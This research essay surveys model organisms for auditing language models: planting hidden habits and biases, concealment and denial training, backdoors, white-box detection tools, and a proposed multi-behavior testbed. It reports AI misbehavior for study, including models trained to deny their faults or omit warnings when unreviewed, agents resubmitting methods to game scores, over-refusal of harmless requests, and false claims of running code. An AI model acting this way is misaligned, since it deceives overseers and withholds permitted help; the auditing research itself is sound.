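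Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes two faults seen in everyday use: models try to look successful, and they often seem barely to try on work that is hard to check, such as conceptual writing. The essay argues that the two are related but have partly separate causes. That seems the most reasonable guess for many pairs of behaviors in released models, and it would complicate audits. Auditors who found that a model exaggerates its success would have reason to check whether it also neglects hard-to-check work, but fixing the exaggeration might not fix the neglect.

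## Do planted behaviors resemble those that arise in ordinary training?

A planted behavior can look just like a natural fault to a user, but researchers usually train it into the model in an unusual way, which affects how easily an auditor can find it. Planting more behaviors in the same way doesn't make any of them more natural, though it can recreate some difficulties of a real audit, such as not knowing how many problems the model has.

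### One habit, seven recipes

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the training recipe matters. The researchers used seven training methods to plant the same three habits in two small base models (OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B), making 61 models, up from 54 in the paper's July 2026 version. The habits were repeating eight false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

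Six of the methods train a finished model further on transcripts, synthetic documents or preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, and direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The researchers used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

The seventh method, integrated training, adds the habit during the training that produced the model. OLMo's developers published their data, including about 378,000 preference pairs from a late stage of training. The researchers took the model from just before that stage, changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs, and ran the stage again. For the habit of favoring Italian food, an AI model rewrote preferred answers so that about 1.2% of the data showed the habit. OLMo learned it alongside everything else in that stage, much as a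 model might pick up a real fault from slightly skewed data.

A stronger habit is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each habit had similar expression rates. In the OLMo models, the rates were 23–31% for the cake facts, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The researchers tried four white-box methods on these models: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens (a variation of the logit lens meant to work better in early layers). They also tried sparse autoencoders but left them out of the main results, because the signal exceeded the noise in only one of twelve models in the main test.

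The figures below are the average probability that the logit lens gave to words related to the habit, when applied to activation differences in OLMo's last layer:

| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0% | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.01% | 0.98% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs only | 0% | 0.01% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 16.2% |
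| Transcripts only | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | Excluded |
| Documents only | 2.4% | 0.02% | Excluded |

The researchers excluded two submarine models because they revealed the habit in ordinary conversation. The smallest values are probably noise, but some differences are large. Training on transcripts alone left a trace of the submarine habit 20 times as strong as integrated training did, although both models brought up submarines about equally often. Documents left the clearest trace for the cake facts, mixed preference pairs for Italian food, and transcripts for submarines.

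Integrated training was more consistent. With activation oracles and steering, its models were essentially always the hardest or second hardest to read, for every habit and both base models. The logit lens gave one exception, Italian food, but that score comes from a middle layer where the researchers judged the lens's readings for that habit to be at or below the noise.

### Why the rankings changed

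The researchers don't know which features of the data made the difference. They prepared the integrated data differently for each habit, which makes this harder to determine. They wrote new pairs for the cake facts, rewrote existing answers for Italian food, and adapted pairs from another dataset for submarines. When they retrained the submarine models on newly written data, the habit generally became harder to read and the ranking of the training methods changed. So at least part of the change in rankings comes from the training text rather than the habit.

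Matching the expression rates created other differences. In OLMo, training on mixed preference pairs took 13,504 examples for the cake facts and only 256 for Italian food, with different learning rates. Nominally the same recipe could therefore leave a strong trace of one habit and a faint trace of another partly because it ran for much longer on the first. Chance is a less likely explanation, since shuffling the order of the training data changed little, but the researchers could run this check only on the cake models, which were hard to interpret anyway.

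Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect in eight comparisons using activation oracles. It lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although Minder and colleagues had found that it makes activation differences harder to read. The eight comparisons give little reason to hope that planting a second behavior would obscure the trace of the first.

### Learning from another organism

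The researchers made another 96 models by training each base model to imitate organisms built on the other, or a model that showed the habit only because it was prompted to. At similar expression rates, activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in their imitators. Imitators of organisms that had learned from preference pairs averaged 6.0%, compared with 10.8% for integrated training, which costs far more. The researchers suggest that artificial-sounding training data makes the habit easy to detect in many organisms, and that imitators avoid this because they aren't trained on that data.

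That can be true even though imitators in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* confessed more readily than the original models. The originals had learned to deny their behavior, and the imitators were slow to learn the denial. An imitator could confess when questioned and still leave little for a white-box tool to find.

Even integrated training covers only one late stage. The researchers expect behaviors learned earlier to be harder to detect, because they would be more entangled with everything else the model learns, but they haven't tested this. The training recipe may also matter less to an auditor who has no clean copy of the model for comparison, since without one the oracles scored about the same on every version of the Italian food habit.

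### Damaged organisms

Planting behaviors often seems to damage models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who found that many released model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than their base models. Most still did well on MMLU, so a knowledge test alone would have missed the damage. Some organisms built on reasoning models also stopped reasoning properly. A Qwen version of the *AuditBench* model that defers to users formatted its reasoning correctly in 56% of answers, down from 100%.

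Tan and colleagues called such organisms "fried", and others objected to the word. One of the *AuditBench* developers replied that the team had deliberately trained its Qwen models without reasoning and had based its main results on Llama. Another critic of the word thought the organisms were about as good at assisting users as before, and that it would be fairer to complain that their planted habits were too conspicuous for a hard auditing test. The developer's explanation probably accounts for the broken reasoning, but not for the loss of coherence in organisms from other projects.

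Wang and colleagues want a good organism to express its planted behavior reliably, keep its general abilities, and produce natural output. They measure ability with MMLU and a graded chat test. For naturalness, an AI judge tries to distinguish the organism's reasoning on math problems from the base model's, and 50% accuracy means that the judge can't tell them apart. A second test translates activation differences into words and counts how many relate to the planted behavior.

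They applied these tests to 80 small models from another project, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The released versions kept 85.7% of the base model's chat score but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them on the same rules with preference pairs repaired much of the damage. Such damage can limit an audit. One released model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked, so an auditor couldn't question it as they could any normal chatbot.

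Wang and colleagues also trained medical model organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, each with one demographic bias. One favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third chose low doses for Asian patients. Training on preference pairs preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the biased answers. Mixing in ordinary chat data, which some researchers recommend for making organisms more natural, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

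Their main remedy is to move the trained model part of the way back toward the base model. If W₀ holds the base model's weights and W_t those after planting, the merged model uses

W_q = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_t.

Researchers can weaken a low-rank adapter without retraining it by scaling its update by q, which gives the weights W₀ + qBA. At q = 0.8, a model with the age bias gave the biased answer about as often as at full strength. At 0.6 and below, it did so too rarely to meet the researchers' threshold. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning both moved toward the base model's. The usable range is fairly narrow, and in a model with several behaviors and one shared q, the behavior that faded first would set the lower limit on q.

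### Are realistic models harder to read?

Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 organisms from the same suite and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to their base model. This is nearly the opposite of what the integrated training results suggest, which is that more realistic organisms are harder to read. The logit lens's success correlated with MMLU scores (0.76) and chat scores (0.61). Likewise, the car-buying models whose abilities recovered most under retraining tended to be the ones on which the logit lens came to work better.

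Damage might disrupt the internal concepts that the logit lens depends on. But the 19 organisms have three different habits, and the submarine habit is the easiest to read with the logit lens and also took less post-hoc training than the cake facts, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the habits.

The medical organisms gave mixed results. The Jacobian lens showed more bias-related words in race-biased models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer in gender-biased models with better chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

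"Realistic" seems to cover two properties that may have opposite effects on how easy a model organism is to audit. Auditing tools may be able to read the concepts in a model that training has not damaged. But they may find less when the training recipe is less artificial. If so, there is little point in ranking organisms on a single scale of realism, or in expecting the most realistic one to be the hardest to audit.

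### Training text that leaks out

Some organisms reveal their planted behavior by repeating their training data. Tan and colleagues collected 18,584 answers from the document-trained Qwen models in *AuditBench* without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the answers still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% raised the subject when the question was unrelated to it, and about half of those also described the planted behavior as an established fact. If the sample was representative, roughly 3% of all answers revealed the behavior in response to an unrelated question.

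A small independent team found similar leaks in many other public organisms, including ones with backdoors. They gave each organism the first few words of a text, collected many continuations, and ranked these by how much more predictable they were to the organism than to a trusted reference model. Text that revealed the behavior was often among the top 10 or 100, and some of it matched the training data word for word. In the team's preliminary results for its own method, an auditor given the top-ranked texts detects 73% of the behaviors in *AuditBench*, compared with the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues reported for their adapter.

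A high score of this kind would be a poor predictor of how well the audit works on a released model. A fault that arises in ordinary training usually has no documents describing it, so the model has no such descriptions to leak. Planting five behaviors with documents would give the model five sets of descriptions to repeat, which might make the audit easier than one would expect with five behaviors.

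### Behaviors that barely appear

Some planted behaviors may be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applied its two preset criteria to 13 of the Qwen organisms in *AuditBench*, and seven passed. The planted behaviors in the six that failed were flattery, deference to mistaken users, self-promotion, loyalty to Russia, exploitable scoring code, and hidden messages in synthetic data. An organism could fail because it rarely showed the behavior or because ordinary Qwen also showed the behavior, which is a particular risk with flattery.

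The Llama versions may do better, but this result should concern anyone who wants to combine these behaviors. The 13 behaviors make 78 pairs, and both behaviors pass in only 21 of them. That count doesn't account for the possibility that combining two behaviors weakens one or both.

These criteria also favor conspicuous behaviors. The cake and Italian food models in *The Model Organism Lottery* would fall well short of the required 50% expression rate. Real faults can be far rarer, as with GPT-6 Astra's falsified labels. Selecting only strong behaviors makes the test cleaner but omits the rare faults that auditors are most likely to miss.

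### The same test on faults nobody planted

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* also makes one of the few direct comparisons between planted and natural behaviors. Its method trains a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior. If the model already tends toward that behavior, a little training should be enough to bring it out. The researchers score the result as

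R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a fraction p, and e(1) is the same after training all of them.

The method distinguished all seven organisms that had passed the check from ordinary Qwen, most clearly when it trained 10–20% of an adapter's parameters. It also worked on two faults that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. Training 15–25% of an adapter brought this out almost as strongly as training all of it, which was not true of two comparison models without the tendency. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adapter trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

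Planted and natural behaviors therefore seem to share at least one property: a little training can reveal both. However, the researchers already knew which faults to look for, and they haven't established how often the method misses a behavior or reports one that isn't there. Their results also don't show whether natural faults leave the same kind of internal trace as planted ones.

### Several artifacts or several problems?

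Suppose researchers use documents to plant flattery, loyalty to Russia and cheating on code tests in one model. Each behavior has its own artificial data, trace and leaks, so an auditor might find all three with the shortcuts that work on a single behavior.

The three behaviors would be linked by the method researchers used to plant them. All the documents would describe PRISM-4, probably in the style of the same AI writer, and the model would learn to deny all three behaviors in the same way. A tool that picked up anything related to PRISM-4 could therefore lead the auditor to all three. Discovering an aim such as pleasing graders would let an auditor predict further faults, whereas discovering PRISM-4 would only show that somebody had written documents about it.

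The planted medical biases lack a shared cause. A model that absorbed stereotypes from its training text might be biased about gender, age and race for the same reason, and probably about other things too. Researchers could add adapters for all three biases to one model, but an auditor who found them would have no reason to expect a fourth.

However, much of the difficulty of a real audit comes from having limited time and not knowing how many problems there are, whether or not the problems share a cause. The volunteers who searched for hidden faces, for example, were distracted by faces unrelated to the ones they missed. Released models also seem to have several loosely connected groups of faults, so a model with unrelated planted behaviors reproduces part of the difficulty of a real audit.

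This is a good argument for using such models to test how auditors search. It is weaker for testing white-box tools, because the training recipe may determine which behavior a tool detects more easily. In logit lens output, a habit planted with transcripts might obscure one planted through integrated training, even if the model showed both equally often. Researchers could mistake this effect of the recipes for a difference between the behaviors. Using one recipe for both wouldn't fully solve the problem, since transcripts alone left a strong trace of submarines and almost none of Italian food.

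### What each design can reproduce

The available designs reproduce different parts of the entanglement in frontier models:

| Design | Several problems compete for attention | Common cause | Close to ordinary training | Answer key known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted behavior | No | No | No | Yes |
| Several unrelated behaviors, planted separately | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One planted aim with 52 habits | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
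| Narrow bad training that spreads | Yes | Probably | Partly | No |
| Several behaviors added through integrated training | Yes | Only if the data contains one | Partly | Yes |
| Production training with known loopholes | Yes | Probably | Mostly | No |

The row on several integrated behaviors is an inference, because *The Model Organism Lottery* planted only one habit in each model. A "Yes" in the last column applies only to the planted behaviors.

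None of these designs provides both behaviors with a natural common cause and a complete list of those behaviors. When one kind of bad training generalizes, as with insecure code or the loopholes that produced Hacker-Opus, the resulting behaviors really do depend on one another, but researchers have to discover afterwards what they are. Researchers who choose every behavior themselves can grade the audit exactly, but the behaviors are linked only in ways the researchers built in or created by accident.

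## How can a testbed with interacting behaviors be built and scored?

No published study seems to have run a testbed of this kind from start to finish, so the following design is a proposal made from parts that researchers have mostly tried separately:

1. Choose two behaviors, A and B, and write down before any training how they might interact and why.
2. Build models with neither behavior, with each alone, and with both, using one recipe and several random seeds.
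3. Measure expression in every finished model, and adjust the models until A appears equally often with and without B.
4. Give the models to auditors in random order, and tell them that each may have any number of planted behaviors, including none.
5. Score each report against the answer key, and test any reported behavior that isn't on it.
6. Train away one behavior, then measure and audit the others again.

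### Four ways to combine behaviors

When researchers add two separately trained adapters to one model, they can give each its own strength:

W′ = W + q₁B₁A₁ + q₂B₂A₂.

Neither adapter's training involves the other behavior, so any interaction arises when the network runs with both changes. This method also gives the cleanest controls, because each one-behavior model contains one of the combined model's adapters, unchanged.

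Its weakness is that an adapter may not work on weights it wasn't trained with. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a base model and then added them to the finished chat model, a method they call grafting. Training the Qwen3-14B chat model directly on bad medical advice made 15.0% of its answers misaligned, but grafting the adapter made only 0.13% misaligned. At three times its normal strength, the grafted adapter produced 15.8%. A second planted behavior probably changes the weights less than chat training does, so an adapter should usually lose less of its effect, but researchers have to check.

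Grafting could still help to build less damaged organisms. Training a finished chat model on synthetic documents also makes it more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. Qwen organisms made this way gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% for grafted organisms and 3% for the unmodified model. Two document-trained behaviors in one model would share this side effect, which an auditor could mistake for a link between them. However, each of Nutter and colleagues' *AuditBench*-style organisms has only one planted behavior, plus concealment training in a second stage. They leave combining several document-trained adapters to future work.

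Researchers can instead train a single adapter on examples of both behaviors. The two must then fit in the same small set of weights and may share some of them. The model can learn flattery and cheating as separate habits if each example shows only one of them, but it may learn them as a single habit if every example shows both, such as a response that lavishly praises the user while delivering code that cheats.

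Training the behaviors one after the other makes the result depend on the order. Training the second behavior can weaken or redirect the first, as new backdoors did in Huang and colleagues' agents. Later training can also strengthen an earlier behavior. Nutter and colleagues' grafted Llama organisms initially scored 32 points lower on a 100-point scale of expression than organisms trained the usual way. After concealment training the gap was 2 points, possibly because that training includes demonstrations of the behavior. Researchers should therefore measure expression after the last training stage and train some models in each order.

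Only the last method, planting one cause that produces several behaviors, creates a common cause on purpose. Anthropic did this with its documents about errors in reward models. A proposed smaller version could train a model on documents saying that users cancel their subscriptions when an assistant gives them bad news, and that the company retires assistants that lose subscribers. Researchers would then train the model on demonstrations of flattery alone. If it also began to hide failed code tests, that would suggest it had learned the aim of avoiding bad news. A control trained on the same demonstrations without the documents would show whether flattery training alone had this effect.

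This model should be paired with a second one, trained to flatter and to hide failed tests through separate adapters, with each behavior expressed at the same rate as in the first. The two models would look much alike in conversation, but only in the first would the behaviors have a common cause.

### Controlling which behavior a model learns

Researchers can partly control which of two behaviors a model learns from the same data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. They then trained another copy on the same answers, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example. Tested without the instruction, this copy answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals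 instead, the model learned the Spanish but not the capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

The method also worked when the two habits never appeared together. After training with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was attached only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

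This suggests a way to make all four kinds of model from one set of examples, though it is untested for hidden behaviors. Suppose every example shows both flattery and cheating. Ordinary training should produce a model that does both. Training with an instruction to flatter should produce a model that mainly cheats, training with an instruction to cheat should produce one that mainly flatters, and training with both instructions should produce one that does little of either. All four models would have trained on the same answers, so differences in training answers couldn't explain differences in their audit results.

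However, the one-behavior models might not be clean controls. In GPT-4.1, suppressing Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capitals, although this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues also used an instruction to prevent insecure code from causing broad misalignment, but a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still elicit the misalignment. If a supposedly flattery-only model still cheats under some prompts, an auditor could lose points for correctly reporting the cheating.

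The strength of the instruction also matters. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on playful, brief answers. When the instruction during training asked for brevity, the finished model was almost as playful as one trained ordinarily but showed almost none of the brevity. In one case, however, an instruction drew out a trait so strongly that training was predicted to reduce the trait. A control made that way could show less of the behavior than an ordinary model. Other instructions are too weak. The prompts in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broad misalignment, perhaps because the model refused. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers had more success with "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

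### Controls and matched expression

The model with neither behavior should go through the same kind of training as the others, but with harmless examples. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used such controls. One of its model organisms omits safety warnings when nobody will review its replies, while the matching control always gives them. Ten black-box attacks, such as writing the start of the model's reply, exposed apparent misbehavior about equally often in the organisms and their controls. A comparison with a model that had not been fine-tuned could have made an attack look useful when it had only detected the fine-tuning.

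A model with two adapters may be more damaged than a model with one, so researchers could give each one-behavior model a second adapter trained on harmless conversations. If they use concealment training, they should give every model the same amount.

Matching how often models express a behavior takes more measurements than researchers usually make. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each organism on 50 scenarios. If two models each show a behavior in 80% of 50 scenarios, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than many interaction effects worth finding. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 490 scenarios per model.

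Researchers can then adjust q₁ and q₂ separately. If adding B lowers A's expression from 80% to 60%, for example, they can strengthen A's adapter until expression returns to 80%. But the stronger adapter may also leave a clearer internal trace, which would make A easier to find. Researchers should therefore audit the combined model before and after the adjustment. Comparing the unadjusted model with the A-only model gives B's total effect on detection, and comparing the adjusted model with the A-only model gives the effect that remains when A's expression is equal.

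Five behaviors make ten pairs, so covering them takes 16 kinds of model: one with no behaviors, five with one and ten with two. If researchers combined behaviors by adding adapters and used 20 seeds, they would train 100 behavior adapters and some harmless ones, then make all 200 two-behavior models without further training. Concealment training after the addition would undo most of this reduction in training, because each combination would need its own concealment run.

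### Scoring a report when the number is unknown

Suppose a model has four planted behaviors: flattery, cheating on code tests, favoring Russia's interests, and inventing citations. The flattery and the cheating come from a planted aim of pleasing whoever judges the work. An auditor submits this invented report:

| Entry | Grade |
|---|---|
| Praises weak essays and business plans | Correct (flattery) |
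| Hard-codes the results that code tests expect | Correct (cheating) |
| Tells users that their poems are excellent | Duplicate of flattery |
| Tries to form an emotional bond with users | False alarm |
| Uses too many bulleted lists | Real, but the control model does it too |
| Does all this because it was trained to keep users engaged | Wrong cause |

The audit succeeds under the *AuditBench* rule, which requires only one correct guess, and fails under a rule that requires all four behaviors. It found two of the four planted behaviors, so its recall is 50%. It has one false alarm and earns no credit for the cause. To tell the false alarm from the unplanted habit, researchers would have to run an expression test for each on both the audited model and the control.

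The two pass-or-fail rules can also give very different reports the same result. If any match is enough, a report that mentions only flattery scores as well as this one. If the auditor must find everything, a careful report with three of the four behaviors fails, while a list of 50 guesses that happens to include all four passes.

Researchers could discourage long lists by asking the auditor for a confidence level with each entry. They would read down from the most confident entry, stop at the second false alarm, and report the recall up to that point. Duplicates and real but unplanted faults would not affect the score. Recall is undefined for models with nothing planted, so those would be scored only on false alarms.

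The cause needs its own score, because auditors have found habits without finding the aim behind them. A lenient judge might accept a vague explanation such as "the model wants approval", so a stricter test would ask the auditor to predict what the model will do in ten new situations. An auditor who has found the aim should predict better than one who has only listed habits. The twin with separately planted behaviors guards against guessing, because an auditor who reports the same common aim for both twins is wrong about one of them.

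The final score depends on how repairing one behavior affects the others. If training away the flattery lowers the cheating rate from 80% to 50%, and the same amount of harmless training lowers it to 75% in a copy of the model, the repair accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points. A new audit would then show whether the flattery had been masking other behaviors.

### How many audits?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the detection rate, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need

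n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94.1,

or 95 audits of models with A alone and 95 of models with both behaviors. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A fall from 60% to 45% takes about 170 audits in each group. If researchers test ten pairs and want to keep the overall risk of a chance finding near 5%, they can test each pair at the 0.5% level, which raises 95 to about 160.

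These calculations assume independent audits, but repeated audits of one model are not independent. Training may happen to leave one copy with obvious flattery and another with subtle flattery, and every audit of a given copy shares that luck. Let m be the number of audits per model, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two audits of the same model. The required number of audits then grows by a factor of

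1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With an invented ρ of 0.2, each group would need:

| Audits per model | Separately trained models | Total audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 38 | 152 |
| 16 | 24 | 384 |
| 64 | 21 | 1,344 |

Researchers need at least 95 × 0.2 = 19 models, however many audits they run on each. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits with each tool on each of the four models that share a behavior. At a correlation of 0.2, those 64 audits per tool would give as much information about the behavior as 16 independent ones. Wang and colleagues' study of medical biases came closer to the better arrangement of many models with few audits each. It ran three audits on each of 163 model organisms, although many of these were versions of the same three biases, produced by a search over training settings.

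Reusing the adapter from each A-only model in a matching combined model can reduce the number of models needed, because differences in how well the adapter learned A affect both models and partly cancel when the two are compared. But more seeds only make the result for that pair of behaviors more certain. Showing that planted behaviors generally mask one another would require testing many pairs.

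### When AI agents do the research

AI agents could make much of this work cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to repair ten alignment failures. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour for ideas.

The ten failures already existed in the models, and the main experiments spread them across five small open models. Sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking were all in Qwen3.5-2B, for example, while deception was in Gemma-2-2B. The agents repaired each failure separately, even when several were in the same model. The researchers checked each repair for damage to general knowledge, math and instruction following, but in these runs they didn't score its effect on the other nine failures.

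Chen and colleagues recognized this gap and ran further experiments in which agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once. The list was different but also included deception and sycophancy. On a 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 submitted versions improved on all ten. Scores for help with harmful requests got worse in 135 versions, usually only slightly. Only two versions were significantly worse on any measure. The researchers conclude that fixing one failure did not measurably worsen another. But the agents were trying to improve all ten measures, so the results don't show what happens when someone repairs only one failure.

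The clearest side effect was reduced helpfulness. The highest-scoring version refused harmless requests too often. It got 48.0 on the combined safety score, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed every check. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. A testbed that counted only the remaining bad behaviors would have rewarded these excessive refusals. The agents' submissions also had to stay coherent and show no increase in evaluation awareness, and a repair test for planted behaviors should include the same checks.

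In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten original failures together in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

Agents that search this hard may overfit to the test they are scored on. In one experiment, the researchers scored agents on a single prompt injection benchmark. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Agents developing auditing tools could similarly learn features specific to one testbed, such as the style of its synthetic documents. The final test should therefore use behaviors, combinations and training recipes that the agents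 haven't encountered.

Chance also becomes a bigger problem when an agent tries many tools. If it tries 150 tools that all have a true detection rate of 60%, with 95 independent audits for each, the best will probably appear to reach about 73%, so researchers need to test the winner again on new models. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They made agents describe each method in a fixed document before seeing its result. A testbed could make agents record the planned number of audits in the same way.

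Some errors would survive all these precautions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that nobody notices. In a testbed, agents might build organisms in which every planted behavior comes with the same odd phrasing, and other agents might find the behaviors by looking for that phrasing. Recall would be high and false alarms low, so scoring against the answer key would not reveal the mistake. People could catch it by reading a sample of the audits to see what evidence the auditors used.
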